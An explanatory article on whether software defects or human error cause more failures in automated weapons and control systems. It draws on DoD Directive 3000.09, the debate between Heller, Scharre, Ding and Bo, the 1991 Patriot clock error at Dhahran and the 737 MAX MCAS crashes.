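# Software bugs and human error as causes of failure in automated weapons and control systems

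## What counts as a failure, and where the human stands

Automated weapons and control systems sense their surroundings, interpret the readings and act on the result, with a person controlling some of these steps or none. They include air-defence batteries, homing missiles and armed drones, as well as civil systems such as aircraft autopilots and driverless cars. Accidents can come from the machine, from the people running it, or from a combination of the two. Machine causes include software defects, which are faults in the code, in the requirements it implements, or in the operator's screens and controls. They also include sensors that accept a false signal as real and recognition software that mistakes one kind of object for another. Human causes include misread displays, tiredness, haste and misplaced trust.

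Whether software bugs or human error is worse matters to the dispute over whether armed forces should require a person to approve each use of force, and how much safety that would add. Settling the dispute requires a broad definition of failure. A system, including its operators, fails when it does something its users did not intend or does not do what they needed, whatever the cause. An air-defense battery fails if it shoots down an airliner, and it also fails if it works perfectly but lets a missile through because the crew left it in the wrong mode.

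### One engagement, step by step

A battery guarding an airfield might have a radar, a control cabin for a small crew, and launchers holding interceptor missiles. If an object appears 60 kilometres away and is heading for the airfield at 250 metres per second, roughly the speed of an airliner, the crew has four minutes before it arrives. A ballistic missile at 1,500 metres per second would cover the same distance in 40 seconds. Real systems differ in detail, but the work generally falls into six steps: detect, track, classify, decide, fire and assess.

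A radar sends out radio pulses, and a processor records a detection when a returning echo exceeds a set threshold. The crew chooses which sector to search, sets the sensitivity and watches the screen. Birds, waves and rain can produce echoes strong enough to exceed the threshold, while a low-flying missile behind a hill produces no echo. An operator can make a mistake by searching the wrong sector or by turning down the sensitivity to clear a cluttered screen.

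The tracking software then joins successive detections into a track, a numbered record of one object's position, speed and heading. When two aircraft cross, the software may swap their identities or split one aircraft into two tracks. Crew members supervise the tracks and discuss them by number with neighbouring units, so a misheard digit can leave two officers talking about different aircraft.

To classify the track, the software compares its speed, altitude and path with stored profiles. It also sends an IFF (identification friend or foe) query, a radio signal that friendly aircraft answer with a coded reply. A missing reply is weak evidence that an aircraft is hostile, since friendly aircraft with broken transponders and airliners without military equipment don't answer either. A profile that is too broad will also match a friendly jet in a steep descent. The crew can check information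 the radar lacks, such as flight plans and airline corridors, and can radio the pilot. But a crew expecting an attack may interpret an ambiguous track as the attack, or may accept the label on the screen without checking it, a tendency known as automation bias.

In the next stage, the decision, the software ranks the threats, works out whether an interceptor can reach each one, and either recommends a shot or, in automatic mode, commits to it. The officer in charge applies the rules of engagement, the standing orders on when force is allowed, and may consult a superior. The software typically errs by applying its rule to a case that the designers did not anticipate. The officer may approve a bad shot in a hurry or hesitate over a good one until it is too late.

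During firing, the machine launches and guides the interceptor, while the crew only presses the button or holds an abort control. The interceptor's seeker may lock on to the wrong object, and the operator may select the wrong track or abort too late. The radar then searches for debris or a continuing track, and the crew decides whether to shoot again. Software that mistakes debris for a surviving missile wastes interceptors. A crew that hits a decoy but believes it destroyed a real attacker starts the next engagement with that false belief.

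Errors at one stage of this sequence carry into the next. The officer sees a track that one program built from detections another program accepted, with a label that a third attached. His approval is an independent check only to the extent that he has information from other sources. If the cabin has neither a flight plan nor radio contact, he can learn little from the screen that the machine has not already used.

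### If the person does nothing

People describe the operator's place by a loop, meaning the cycle from detection to action, and they use the phrases loosely. Asking what happens if the operator does nothing separates them well enough:

- With a human in the loop, there is no shot. The system cannot act until a person approves.
- With a human on the loop, the battery fires. It acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it.
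- With the human out of the loop, the battery fires, and nobody could have stopped it.

The level of human control over a single battery can change when someone turns a switch, but it can also change while the setting stays the same. For example, an operator who has only three seconds to use an abort control is on the loop by design but, for most purposes, out of the loop in practice.

American policy instead classifies weapons by who selects the target. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, has no glossary entry for any of the three loops. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. "Operator-supervised" systems, which an operator can override, are a subclass of these, so a battery with a human on the loop counts as an autonomous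 weapon under the directive. The 2012 version had "human operator" in this definition and the 2023 version has only "operator", but as Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out, the new text also defines an operator as a person, so the deletion changes little.

A semi-autonomous weapon, by contrast, is meant to engage only the individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. A specific group can be a particular flight of enemy aircraft, but not a model of aircraft. A crew that sets its battery to shoot at anything matching a certain missile type therefore has not selected a target under the directive. The Department of Defense allows the weapon to do nearly everything else, including acquiring, tracking and identifying potential targets, prioritizing the selected ones, timing the shot and guiding the missile to its target.

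The terms "in the loop" and "out of the loop" don't fit "fire and forget" homing missiles well, because the operator is needed to launch the missile but has no role after that. The directive still classes these missiles as semi-autonomous, provided that tactics and procedures maximize the likelihood that the seeker will find only the chosen target when it switches on.

Even senior people get the policy on autonomous weapons wrong. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, then a division chief in the Pentagon's counter-drone office, said that existing policy required a human within the decision cycle to authorise an engagement. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, said he was "simply wrong". A defence official made a similar claim in 2026, saying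 that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. That is hard to reconcile with the directive, which defines autonomous weapons as those that work without further intervention by an operator and sets out a review by which senior officials can approve them. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the Arms Control Association noted that the 2023 revision, like the original, did not explain "appropriate levels".

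A US targeting doctrine approved in April 2026 adds another meaning of "human in the loop". NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, says the doctrine uses the term for systems in which a human initiates actions, and foresees a move to systems in which AI initiates them "with human monitoring". The second arrangement sounds like a human on the loop, but the wording doesn't specify whether a human must approve each action. When a battery recommends a shot and an officer approves it, the machine has initiated the action, yet nothing would have happened without the officer. A promise to keep a human in the loop could mean that a human initiates each action or that a human must approve it, so it is worth asking each time what the system does if the human doesn't respond.

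### False alarms and misses

A false alarm occurs when the system or its operator treats something harmless as a threat. A miss occurs when either one treats a threat as harmless or fails to notice it. Reducing one kind of error tends to increase the other because harmless and hostile objects can produce similar sensor readings.

Suppose the software gives every track a score for how threatening it appears. Harmless tracks score 0 on average and real threats score *d*, and both sets of scores spread around their averages in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The system raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold *t*. If Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve lying below x, then:

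false-alarm rate = 1 − Φ(t)

miss rate = Φ(t − d)

Raising the threshold *t* lowers the false alarm rate and raises the miss rate. When *d* = 2, a threshold of 1 makes both rates about 16%. At a threshold of 2, false alarms fall to 2.3% and misses rise to 50%. At 0, false alarms are 50% and misses are 2.3%. Only a larger *d*, meaning a better separation between friend and enemy, lowers both rates. With *d* = 3 and the threshold midway, each is just under 7%. A sharper radar, a second source of identification, or more time to watch the track can increase *d*. Without such an improvement, whoever sets the threshold has to choose which error the system will make more often.

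The number of objects of each kind also matters. If 1,000 harmless aircraft and 10 missiles pass in the first of these cases, the system raises about 159 false alarms and 8 true ones, and misses about 2 missiles. Roughly 19 in 20 alarms are then false, and the crew will learn that most alarms are wrong. Moving the threshold to 2 reduces the false alarms to 23 but increases the number of missed missiles to 5.

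People also have thresholds, which shift with circumstances. A crew that came under attack an hour ago needs less evidence than one on a quiet watch. The error an inattentive operator causes depends on the loop arrangement. With a human in the loop, who must approve every shot, inattention leads to missed threats, while with a human on the loop, it lets the machine's false alarms through.

### The causes listed in Directive 3000.09

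The Department of Defense defines failure as an actual or perceived loss of intended functionality, or an inability of the system to perform as intended or designed. It then lists causes, but does not claim the list is complete. The table below gives those causes in the directive's order on the left and shows on the right how each might arise in the engagement at the airfield.

| Cause in the directive | Example at the airfield |
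|---|---|
| Human error | An officer reads the altitude of the wrong track |
| Faulty human-machine interaction | The display gives no clear sign that the battery is in automatic mode |
| Malfunctions | A radar component overheats and its range readings drift |
| Communications degradation | Word of a returning friendly flight never reaches the cabin |
| Software coding errors | A mistake in the tracking code swaps two crossing aircraft |
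| Enemy cyber-attacks or infiltration into the industrial supply chain | A saboteur alters a component before the battery enters service |
| Jamming | Radio noise hides an attacker's echo |
| Spoofing | A false signal creates an aircraft that is not there |
| Decoys | A cheap drone with a large radar echo draws an interceptor |
| Other enemy countermeasures or actions | An attacker flies along an airline corridor |
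| Unanticipated situations on the battlefield | An ally's new drone matches no stored profile |

The list includes human error alongside coding errors and enemy deception, but it doesn't rank the causes or give their frequencies. The categories also overlap. If software accepts a spoofed track and a hurried officer approves the shot, an investigator could attribute the accident to spoofing, human error or faulty human-machine interaction, and the choice may depend on where the inquiry stops. "Software coding errors" is also a narrower category than software defects. A program that correctly implements a bad requirement contains no coding error, so its failure may be classed as an unanticipated situation. These problems carry over into counts of accidents by cause.

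The list has barely changed since the first version of the directive in November 2012. The Federation of American Scientists quoted that version at the time as listing "human-machine interaction failures", where the present text has "faulty human-machine interaction"; the causes and their order are the same. The present text took effect on 25 January 2023, and AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) still described it as the current directive in June 2026. It may not last, because a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year, according to Mondaq's legal briefing *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI*. The deadline for the update passed on 3 September. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) favours updating the existing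 definitions over replacing them.

The main failure the directive addresses is the "unintended engagement", meaning the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target, including unacceptable collateral damage. This covers false alarms that end in a shot but not misses, since a missile that gets through involves no use of force by the defender. The Department of Defense accounts for misses by specifying that minimising failure means reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels "while meeting mission objectives", not reaching the lowest possible risk by never engaging, which would make a battery useless.

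### Three separate questions

"Are machines or people the greater danger?" combines three questions: which source fails more often, which does more harm per failure, and which failures someone can correct in time. The claim that people make most of the mistakes is about frequency. The warning that one bug can affect a whole fleet is about harm. The demand for a human in the loop is based on the belief that a person can correct failures in time.

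A rough formula keeps them apart. If *p* is the chance of a failure in one engagement, *h* the harm that an uncorrected failure does, and *c* the share of failures that someone corrects in time, then:

expected harm per engagement = p × h × (1 − c)

Some invented figures show how the ranking can reverse. Suppose crews make a serious error in 1 engagement in 100, a colleague catches half of these errors, and each uncorrected one destroys one aircraft. The expected loss is 0.01 × 1 × 0.5, or 0.005 aircraft per engagement. Suppose also that a software defect causes a failure in only 1 engagement in 1,000, but each uncorrected failure destroys ten aircraft because several batteries run the same code. If crews catch a tenth of these failures, the expected loss is 0.001 × 10 × 0.9, or 0.009, nearly twice the loss from crew error even though the software fails a tenth as often. If crews could catch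 60% of the software failures, the expected loss from them would fall to 0.004, and crew error would again cause the greater loss.

Correcting an error in time can mean meeting either of two deadlines. The shorter one is the current engagement. The directive defines an operator-supervised weapon as one whose operators must be able to step in, even after a system failure, "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". At the airfield, operators would have to notice the error, understand it and act within four minutes for the slow object or 40 seconds for the fast one, less any time used by earlier steps. The longer deadline is the next engagement. Once engineers have found a defect, they can send the repair to every battery that runs the code, but to rid its crews of a bad habit an army has to retrain them and then their replacements.

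## Four positions on machine error and human control

In debates about autonomous weapons, writers who think people are the weaker part point to how often soldiers make mistakes. Others want a person to approve each shot, often because of the harm a single fault can do before anyone stops it. Some scholars of accidents and of criminal law doubt that failures can be divided into human and machine ones. Many lawyers and ethicists want a person to decide whether to kill, even if a machine would make fewer mistakes.

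### People as the weaker part

Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law in Copenhagen, argued in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023) that critics of autonomous weapons compare them with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately, reasons well, keeps fear and anger out of his judgment and does what he meant to do. Heller wants critics to compare the weapons with real soldiers instead.

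Heller judges autonomous weapons by international humanitarian law, the law on conduct in war, and mainly by its rules of distinction, which forbids intentional attacks on civilians, and proportionality, which forbids attacks that would do civilians excessive harm for the military advantage expected. He would allow a state to use an autonomous weapon in a given kind of combat only if the weapon would comply with these rules at least as well as human soldiers. If it would comply better, he thinks the existing duty to spare civilians would oblige a state that had the weapon to use it.

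Heller argues that much of distinction consists of recognising objects. Soldiers may shoot an enemy in uniform whatever he intends, but must hold fire when he raises his hands or a white flag. Machines are getting better at spotting such things. Heller grants that some cases require human understanding, such as Human Rights Watch's example of a soldier who comes upon children playing with toy guns, with their frightened mother nearby. But he also considers the state the soldier is likely to be in. He imagines a new recruit who hasn't slept for 36 hours, has recently watched a friend die, and meets fifteen-year-old boys with realistic guns in the middle of a noisy fight. That soldier probably won't read the scene correctly, even though a human being could.

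Most of the evidence in the article comes from psychology experiments, two of which closely resemble air-defence work. In one, researchers showed operators of the US Army's Patriot system one aircraft at a time, with some cues suggesting it was friendly and others suggesting it was hostile. The operators judged the same cues differently depending on the order in which they appeared, and relied most on misleading cues that came early. In the other, naval officers trained in air defence assessed approaching aircraft in six 18-minute scenarios. They ignored how common each kind of aircraft was and gave more weight to evidence that supported their conclusions. The experienced officers showed the same biases as the trainees.

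Other studies tested decisions to shoot. In a Norwegian study, 59% of severely sleep-deprived cadets were willing to obey an order to shoot at people whom nobody had positively identified as combatants. In another study, anxiety nearly doubled police officers' rate of wrong decisions, and anxious officers shot almost one in five surrendering suspects. Heller sees little hope in better training. According to a US Army review, the usual remedies, such as considering the opposite of one's decision, take time that soldiers in combat may not have. According to a Canadian review, a broad solution is unlikely.

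These experiments show that people err in predictable ways under stress, but they don't measure how many errors a crew makes per hundred engagements. Heller also counts poor marksmanship against soldiers, citing an Army simulation in which 62% could not hit three targets in four. Marksmanship matters for riflemen but hardly at all for a battery whose interceptors guide themselves.

The evidence on machines is thinner. Heller cites a Chinese company's system that sorted photographs of consumer goods into a thousand categories with 94.78% accuracy, about the same as people. It still got about one photograph in 19 wrong, though nobody was trying to hide the objects. Heller also relies heavily on precision, but precision spares bystanders only when the weapon has picked the right target.

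In *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, a rejoinder to his critics, Heller (2025) called his view a prediction that could prove wrong, and he didn't claim that machines are better yet. He thought they might overtake soldiers in the air and at sea in the near future, but conceded that they might never do so in close fighting in cities. The state that wants to use the weapon has to show that it meets the standard. Heller is optimistic because he believes militaries can improve machines more easily than people. A machine can train on far more situations than a soldier can, and no exercise reproduces a soldier's real fear of death. The roboticist Ronald Arkin argued similarly in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2015 that "warfighting robots could reduce civilian casualties" and that it was too early to call for a ban.

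If people are this unreliable, putting one in charge of the machine may not help much. Campaigners usually ask for "meaningful human control". Heller takes his typical example from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which campaigns for limits on these weapons. Under its proposed conditions, the person must fully understand the situation in the target area, have enough time to deliberate, and be able to stop the attack quickly. Heller objects that only the same imaginary soldier could meet these conditions. People who work with machines are also prone to automation bias and to the opposite error, rejecting a machine's correct proposals because they trust it too little. In the rejoinder Heller concludes that "we want humans in the loop if we cannot trust autonomous weapons", and out of the loop if we can.

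### A person to stop a run of errors

That rule works only if a state can tell in advance whether to trust a weapon. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), Paul Scharre, then at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argued that a machine may do better than people in normal conditions and still fail badly in conditions its designers did not foresee. He left the legal questions aside, assumed that the weapon could fight lawfully in most conditions, and asked how much damage it could do in the rest.

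He calls the underlying weakness brittleness. A machine follows its program exactly, even when circumstances have made the program wrong, whereas a person can notice the problem and depart from the instructions.

Scharre separates the chance of a failure from its consequences. A system's "damage potential", as he calls it, depends on how hazardous its task and surroundings are and on how long a failure lasts before someone corrects it. A driverless car, for example, can do less harm on a closed track than among pedestrians. An operator in the loop has a chance to see the first mistake before the second one happens, while one on the loop has to react to a failure already in progress. With nobody in either position, the weapon may continue until it runs out of ammunition.

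A hypothetical example shows how much the delay matters. Suppose a battery has 12 interceptors, can fire one every ten seconds, and runs software that mistakes returning friendly aircraft for enemies. If an officer has to approve each shot and recognises the mistake after the first, the battery fires one wrong shot. If it fires automatically and the crew need a minute to understand the problem and stop it, it fires six. If nobody can stop it, it fires all 12. Ten batteries with the same software in the same conditions would fire 10, 60 and 120 wrong shots respectively.

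A common-cause failure occurs when one fault makes several copies of a system fail together. Scharre warns of "mass fratricide", in which large numbers of weapons attack their own side, and lists hacking, enemy manipulation, unexpected surroundings, malfunctions and software errors as possible triggers. Better testing would reduce the risk but not remove it, because a complex system can interact with its surroundings in too many ways for anyone to check them all. He accepts that keeping a person in the loop may put a military at a disadvantage, and leaves commanders to weigh that against the risk. Whenever possible, though, he prefers "centaur" systems, which combine the machine's speed and precision with a person's flexibility.

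Heller could accept nearly all of this and still prefer the machine. He compares civilian deaths, and a weapon whose failures are rare but clustered might kill fewer civilians over a whole war than soldiers who make single mistakes every day. But the total is hard to estimate beforehand if the clusters come from conditions the tests left out. Timing also matters, because losing ten aircraft in one night of a tense standoff could start a war that the same losses spread over a year would not. Scharre lists unintended escalation among the dangers.

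The human fail-safe also has a weak point, since an officer who sees only the machine's display is hardly an independent check. He may approve the second shot as he approved the first, and requiring his approval will then only slow the run of shots. Mistakes by ten separate crews may also be less independent than they seem. The Patriot operators in Heller's evidence tended to be misled by the same early cues, and crews who share training, orders and a display may well make the same mistakes.

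### Failures with more than one author

Scharre's belief that some accidents are unavoidable comes from normal accidents theory, which the sociologist Charles Perrow set out in 1984. The theory applies to systems that are both complex, meaning their parts interact in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, meaning a small problem spreads before anyone can intervene. Such systems need a central authority that can act fast, because of the tight coupling, and people on the spot who understand the details, because of the complexity. No organisation can fully meet both needs, so normal accidents theorists expect some accidents however hard people try to prevent them.

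High reliability theorists are more hopeful. They studied organisations that run complex and dangerous equipment with excellent safety records, such as the US Navy's nuclear aircraft carrier and submarine communities. They believe these organisations achieve such records because their members defer to expertise, study their failures, and move authority between the centre and the front line as the situation requires. Some scholars have proposed the same approach for autonomous weapons.

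Jeffrey Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, objects that people who apply these theories to military software start too late, when the equipment is already in service. His own "software development lifecycle theory" begins with the purchase. Militaries usually buy software through a "waterfall" process. Officials fix the requirements, a contractor designs and writes the program, and the soldiers who will use it can comment only near the end. Ding describes three ways this leads to accidents. Contractors who hear little from users build confusing displays and controls. They also don't learn how crews will actually use the system, so some faults stay hidden. And when soldiers do report a fault during final testing, it is often too late and too expensive to change the design.

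In Ding's article, John Hawley, an engineering psychologist with the US Army Research Laboratory, recalled an early Patriot interface so sensitive that "an insect could land on it even and change the settings". The Army had already spent the money and fielded the interface anyway.

Ding counts software as a failure when it doesn't meet its users' needs, even if it passed every technical test. An inquiry that uses a narrower definition will blame the crew for errors that a badly specified display led them to make.

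Ding's evidence comes from three accidents (the USS *Vincennes* shootdown of 1988, the Patriot friendly-fire incidents of 2003 and the USS *McCain* collision of 2017) and from the 2021 Kabul airlift, where software developed more iteratively performed well. These four cases can show that early design choices contributed to accidents, but not how often this happens, since other systems bought the same way may never have had a serious accident. He also cites a study of military aviation mishaps that placed 70 to 90% of safety-relevant decisions in the concept stage, but this figure doesn't measure the share of accidents those decisions caused.

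He thinks more accidents are avoidable than the normal accidents theorists do. He argues that the failed Patriot interception at Dhahran in 1991 was not a "normal" accident, because specialists understood the fault and had a fix for it. If he is right, some of the runs of errors that worry Scharre come from slow repairs, and closer contact between crews and programmers could prevent them without requiring a person to approve each shot.

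In *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, Marta Bo (2025) rejects the comparison between people and autonomous weapon systems (AWS) that Heller relies on. Bo, who researches international criminal law at the Asser Institute, points out that armed forces mostly combine the two, and that Britain's Ministry of Defence calls such teaming its "default approach". People shape the system early, when they label its training data and decide what should count as a target. Its output then influences the choices of the people who use it. One source told +972 Magazine that he spent about 20 seconds on each target marked by Lavender, an Israeli system that nominates people for attack.

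A labeller's mistake may therefore pass through the software and lead to a wrong strike, approved by an officer who had little chance of spotting it. The officer did make an error, but Bo calls mistakes "forced errors" when earlier faults in the system made them inevitable. She thinks the speed and scale of such arrangements give them even more potential for error than autonomous weapons, although a person formally approves every strike.

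She also doubts that anyone can measure the difference between human and machine performance. Militaries are secretive and statistics on human targeting errors are lacking, so there is no clear benchmark for human performance. A machine's accuracy on a test sample may not carry over to new circumstances, and states have not agreed on how many errors are too many. Heller calls the missing benchmarks a legitimate concern, but thinks experiments and shooting records give a fair indication of how likely soldiers are to err. He accepts that human-machine teams need study too, though he expects some states, especially poorer ones, to replace soldiers directly with autonomous weapons.

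In 2021, Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts reached a conclusion close to Bo's by studying air-defence systems. They argued that decades of added automation had reduced operators to supervisors with little meaningful control over particular uses of force, even where a human formally remained in charge.

If most failures have several causes, it may make little sense to ask what percentage of them people cause. Suppose an accident needed both a confusing display and a tired officer. Either a better display or a rested officer would have prevented it, so in a sense each fault caused the whole accident. But an army still has to decide whether the officer should approve the next shot. It can ask how many accidents there would be with him, without him, or with him and a better display, and those numbers could differ greatly even if every accident has several causes. Heller makes much the same point when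 he says that whether these systems help or hinder human judgment is an empirical question.

### Human control as a duty

The earlier arguments concern how many failures there are and how much harm they do, but the International Committee of the Red Cross, a humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, has made an argument about the operator's intent. In a 2018 report that Heller quotes at length, it proposed that an attack can be ethical only if the intent of the person who starts it is "directly linked" to the outcome. An operator who attacks a specific armoured vehicle currently at a street corner meets that condition. One who sends out a weapon to attack anything matching a vehicle's signature, across several square kilometres and over some hours, does not know what it will hit, where or when. The Red Cross suggested that such an operator is not applying his intent to each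 attack. This objection would apply even if every vehicle the weapon hit were an enemy tank.

Christof Heyns (2017), a former UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, spoke of "death by algorithm" and held that the decision to kill is so grave that a human should make it afresh each time. He thought that a machine, having neither morality nor mortality, cannot weigh the decision properly, even if it is more accurate than a person. Letting a machine decide may also amount to treating the victim as an object.

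*Crimes of Dispassion* extends the concern to the people who use the weapons, arguing that authorised, routine killing by machine dehumanises them too and erodes their moral restraint. If so, the weapons might also lead to more unlawful killing, so the argument makes a prediction about results as well as a claim about duty. Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, stress that machines have no conception of the value of life, and doubt that comparing machines with people helps the moral debate. Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, take no position on whether machines can outperform soldiers, because they think their argument about the limits of law applies either way.

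Another reason for keeping a person in control is that somebody should answer for a wrongful death. The law of war crimes is mainly about intended harm, so if an autonomous weapon kills civilians whom nobody meant to kill, there may be no one to convict. Heller replies that the same is true when a missile malfunctions or a soldier honestly mistakes another vehicle for a tank, and that this gap in liability is a concern only if autonomous weapons widen it. Bo doesn't think lawyers should accept the existing gap, and expects the law to move towards punishing people who ignored a known risk or failed to supervise. But she notes that in some aviation cases pilots were still blamed after automated systems had taken over most of the control. An officer with only 20 seconds and a label on a screen could likewise be held formally responsible for a decision he barely made.

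Heller responds to the moral arguments by denying that an autonomous weapon decides anything. It carries out rules that people wrote and activated, so a person has decided to kill, though in general terms. Militaries have long killed this way. The Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the early 1960s, will attack any submarine it finds within range, and soldiers fire barrages into areas where they suspect an enemy but can't see one. The people below are as faceless to a bomber crew at 25,000 feet as they would be to a machine. Someone under shellfire can't tell whether a person or a machine fired.

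These comparisons show that critics can't object to autonomous weapons alone, though some may be willing to condemn the barrages too. But the comparisons leave out differences of degree. A torpedo launched at a sonar contact searches a limited stretch of sea with few civilians in it. A drone that searches a town for several hours is much further removed from a human decision about a particular target.

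Heller mainly objects that someone who holds these views must reject autonomous weapons even if they would kill fewer civilians. He concedes that he can't refute a person who accepts that consequence, but many don't. Heyns himself wrote in 2013 that if robots could comply with the law better than people, there might be an obligation to use them. The philosopher Robert Sparrow, another critic of the weapons, grants that fewer non-combatant deaths would make a strong case for deploying them.

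### The facts in dispute

Much of the disagreement between Heller, Scharre, Ding and Bo is about six matters of fact. Accident records can help with these, but not with the question of whether a state owes its enemies a human decision.

One question is whether machine errors repeat. If they mostly happen singly, it is reasonable to compare their total with the total for soldiers, as Heller wants to. If one defect tends to cause a run of failures across many weapons, an average from peacetime tests will be a poor guide to failures at the worst point in a war, and Scharre's case for a fail-safe becomes stronger. If Ding is right, how long a run lasts also depends on how quickly the contractor repairs a known fault.

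It also matters whether an enemy can induce the errors. A combination of conditions that makes the software fail may rarely occur by chance, but an opponent who discovers it will reproduce it as often as he can. The error rate measured in testing then no longer predicts the rate in combat. People fall for tricks too, so the comparison between people and software depends on whether a trick that works on one copy of the software works on every copy, and on how soon crews and programmers learn to recognise it.

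Heller lists many biases, but how often people err is less certain, because many of the experiments deliberately put their subjects in difficult conditions. His case is weaker if trained crews in real cabins do much better, but if they do just as badly, that also counts against Scharre, who relies on such people to stop the machine.

Even good figures for people and machines might not be comparable. A fair test would use the same targets, warning time and definition of a mistake for both. Bo doubts this is possible without benchmarks for human decisions. Trabucco and Heller (2022) wrote in *Beyond the Ban* that systematic comparison was "completely absent" from the debate, although they thought research could supply it for particular combat situations.

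Under Heller's rule, people are in the loop only if the weapon is untrustworthy. But a reviewer who errs more often than the machine can still make it safer if he recognises some of its mistakes and seldom blocks its correct proposals. He adds little but delay and someone to blame if he approves almost everything, and he can also let real attackers through by refusing too much.

A reviewer who could catch an error also needs time to do it. At the airfield, four minutes might be enough for a radio call to the approaching aircraft, but 40 seconds probably would not be.

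## How software defects cause failures that repeat

A software defect is part of the program, so the program will fail whenever the defect's trigger occurs, meaning the particular input or situation that exposes it. Every other copy that meets the same conditions will fail too. The trigger may not occur for years, so a long period without accidents may mean only that the trigger is rare. By contrast, an officer who reads the altitude of the wrong aircraft may never repeat the slip, and the officer in the next battery probably did not make it at the same moment.

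Scharre's warning about runs of errors depends on this pattern. The defect may be in the code, in the requirements the code implements, or in the screens and controls that people use, and its location partly determines how long a run lasts and whether an operator can end it.

### The Patriot's clock at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. The Patriot battery protecting Dhahran's air base never fired at it. The General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, examined the failure in *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992). Its investigators interviewed the officials who maintained the software and checked selected machine instructions.

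After a Patriot radar first detects a missile, the software multiplies the missile's speed by the time elapsed to predict where it should appear next. The software then processes only the echoes from the range gate, a small region around that point. If the object appears inside the gate, the software confirms it as a Scud and keeps tracking it. An error in the time therefore moves the gate away from the missile.

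The battery's clock counted tenths of a second from the moment the crew switched the system on. To get seconds, the program multiplied the count by 0.1. Just as one third has no exact decimal form, 0.1 has no exact binary form. Its digits run 0.000110011001100... without end. The computer's registers held only 24 bits, so the program used a shortened version. Robert Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, an article of July 1992, gave its value:

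stored value = 0.1 × (1 − 2⁻²⁰) ≈ 0.0999999046

Every converted time was therefore too short by about one part in a million. Over 100 hours, or 360,000 seconds, that adds up:

360,000 × 2⁻²⁰ ≈ 0.3433 seconds

GAO calculated how far the error displaced the range gate as the hours passed:

| Hours since start-up | Clock error (seconds) | Displacement of range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
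| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After eight hours the gate had shifted by 20% of its size. Army officials told GAO that the system could not track a Scud once the shift reached 50%, which would take about 20 hours. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours. A displacement of 687 metres implies a missile travelling at about 2,000 metres per second. At the Scud speed given in GAO's text, 3,750 miles per hour, the displacement would be about 575 metres. Either distance is several times the 137 metres at which tracking failed.

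Skeel noticed that this explanation was incomplete. Tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, not on the time since start-up. If the program had shortened both times in the same way, the errors would have almost cancelled out when one was subtracted from the other. He learned that when programmers adapted the 20-year-old software to fast ballistic missiles, they added a more accurate conversion routine, but not in all of the roughly half a dozen places that needed it.

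If two pulses were exactly one second apart after 100 hours, the program would compute an interval of 0.999999 seconds using the old conversion for both. Using the new conversion for the later pulse and the old one for the earlier pulse, it would compute 1.3433 seconds. The defect arose because the improved conversion had replaced the old one in only some places, and keeping the old one everywhere would have done less harm.

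A long run time triggered the failure. The Army had intended the Patriot for Europe, where batteries would move often and operate for only a few hours in one place. In the Gulf, it put them in permanent positions and left them running. Restarting a battery would have taken 60 to 90 seconds and reset its clock to zero.

The Army had two weeks' warning. On 11 February the Patriot Project Office in Alabama received data from Israel showing the 20% shift after eight hours. Israeli commanders had attached recorders to their batteries, but American commanders had decided against it for fear that a recorder might shut the system down. The officials thought the Israelis' long run times were unusual, but they corrected the software and released the new version on 16 February. According to GAO, they did not use the Israeli data to work out how long a battery could run before it became useless. On 21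 February they told users that "very long run times" could shift the gate, but did not say how long was too long.

*Deadly Round-Off Error* (Sağlam, 2016), a student paper based on earlier studies and congressional hearings, reports that the tapes with the new software left the United States on 23 February without the highest delivery priority. They reached Dhahran on the 26th, the day after the attack.

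Several people could have prevented the failure, but the crew on duty had little chance to. Sağlam writes that the crew expected the missile, because a unit further forward had tracked it, yet saw no sign of it on their screens. Requiring an officer to approve every shot would have made no difference, because the machine never proposed one.

The defect prevented the battery from engaging the Scud, but a working clock might not have saved the soldiers. Skeel mentions serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all.

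### MCAS and the pilots it relied on

Software can also cause an accident by doing exactly what its designers specified. Boeing's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), a flight-control function on the 737 MAX airliner, pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air. MCAS used only one such sensor at a time, so when that sensor gave a false reading, MCAS repeatedly pushed down the nose of an aircraft that had been flying normally. Two aircraft crashed, a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, killing 346 people.

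Programmers usually test whether software meets its requirements. MCAS could pass such a test because its requirements allowed one false sensor reading to move the aircraft. To find the problem, someone had to question the requirements by asking what would happen if the sensor was wrong.

Such a problem may not show up quickly in service either. If a sensor gave this kind of false reading on one flight in 200,000, almost no pilot would ever encounter it. But in a fleet making 1,000 flights a day, it would happen about every 200 days, and each affected aircraft would respond in the same way.

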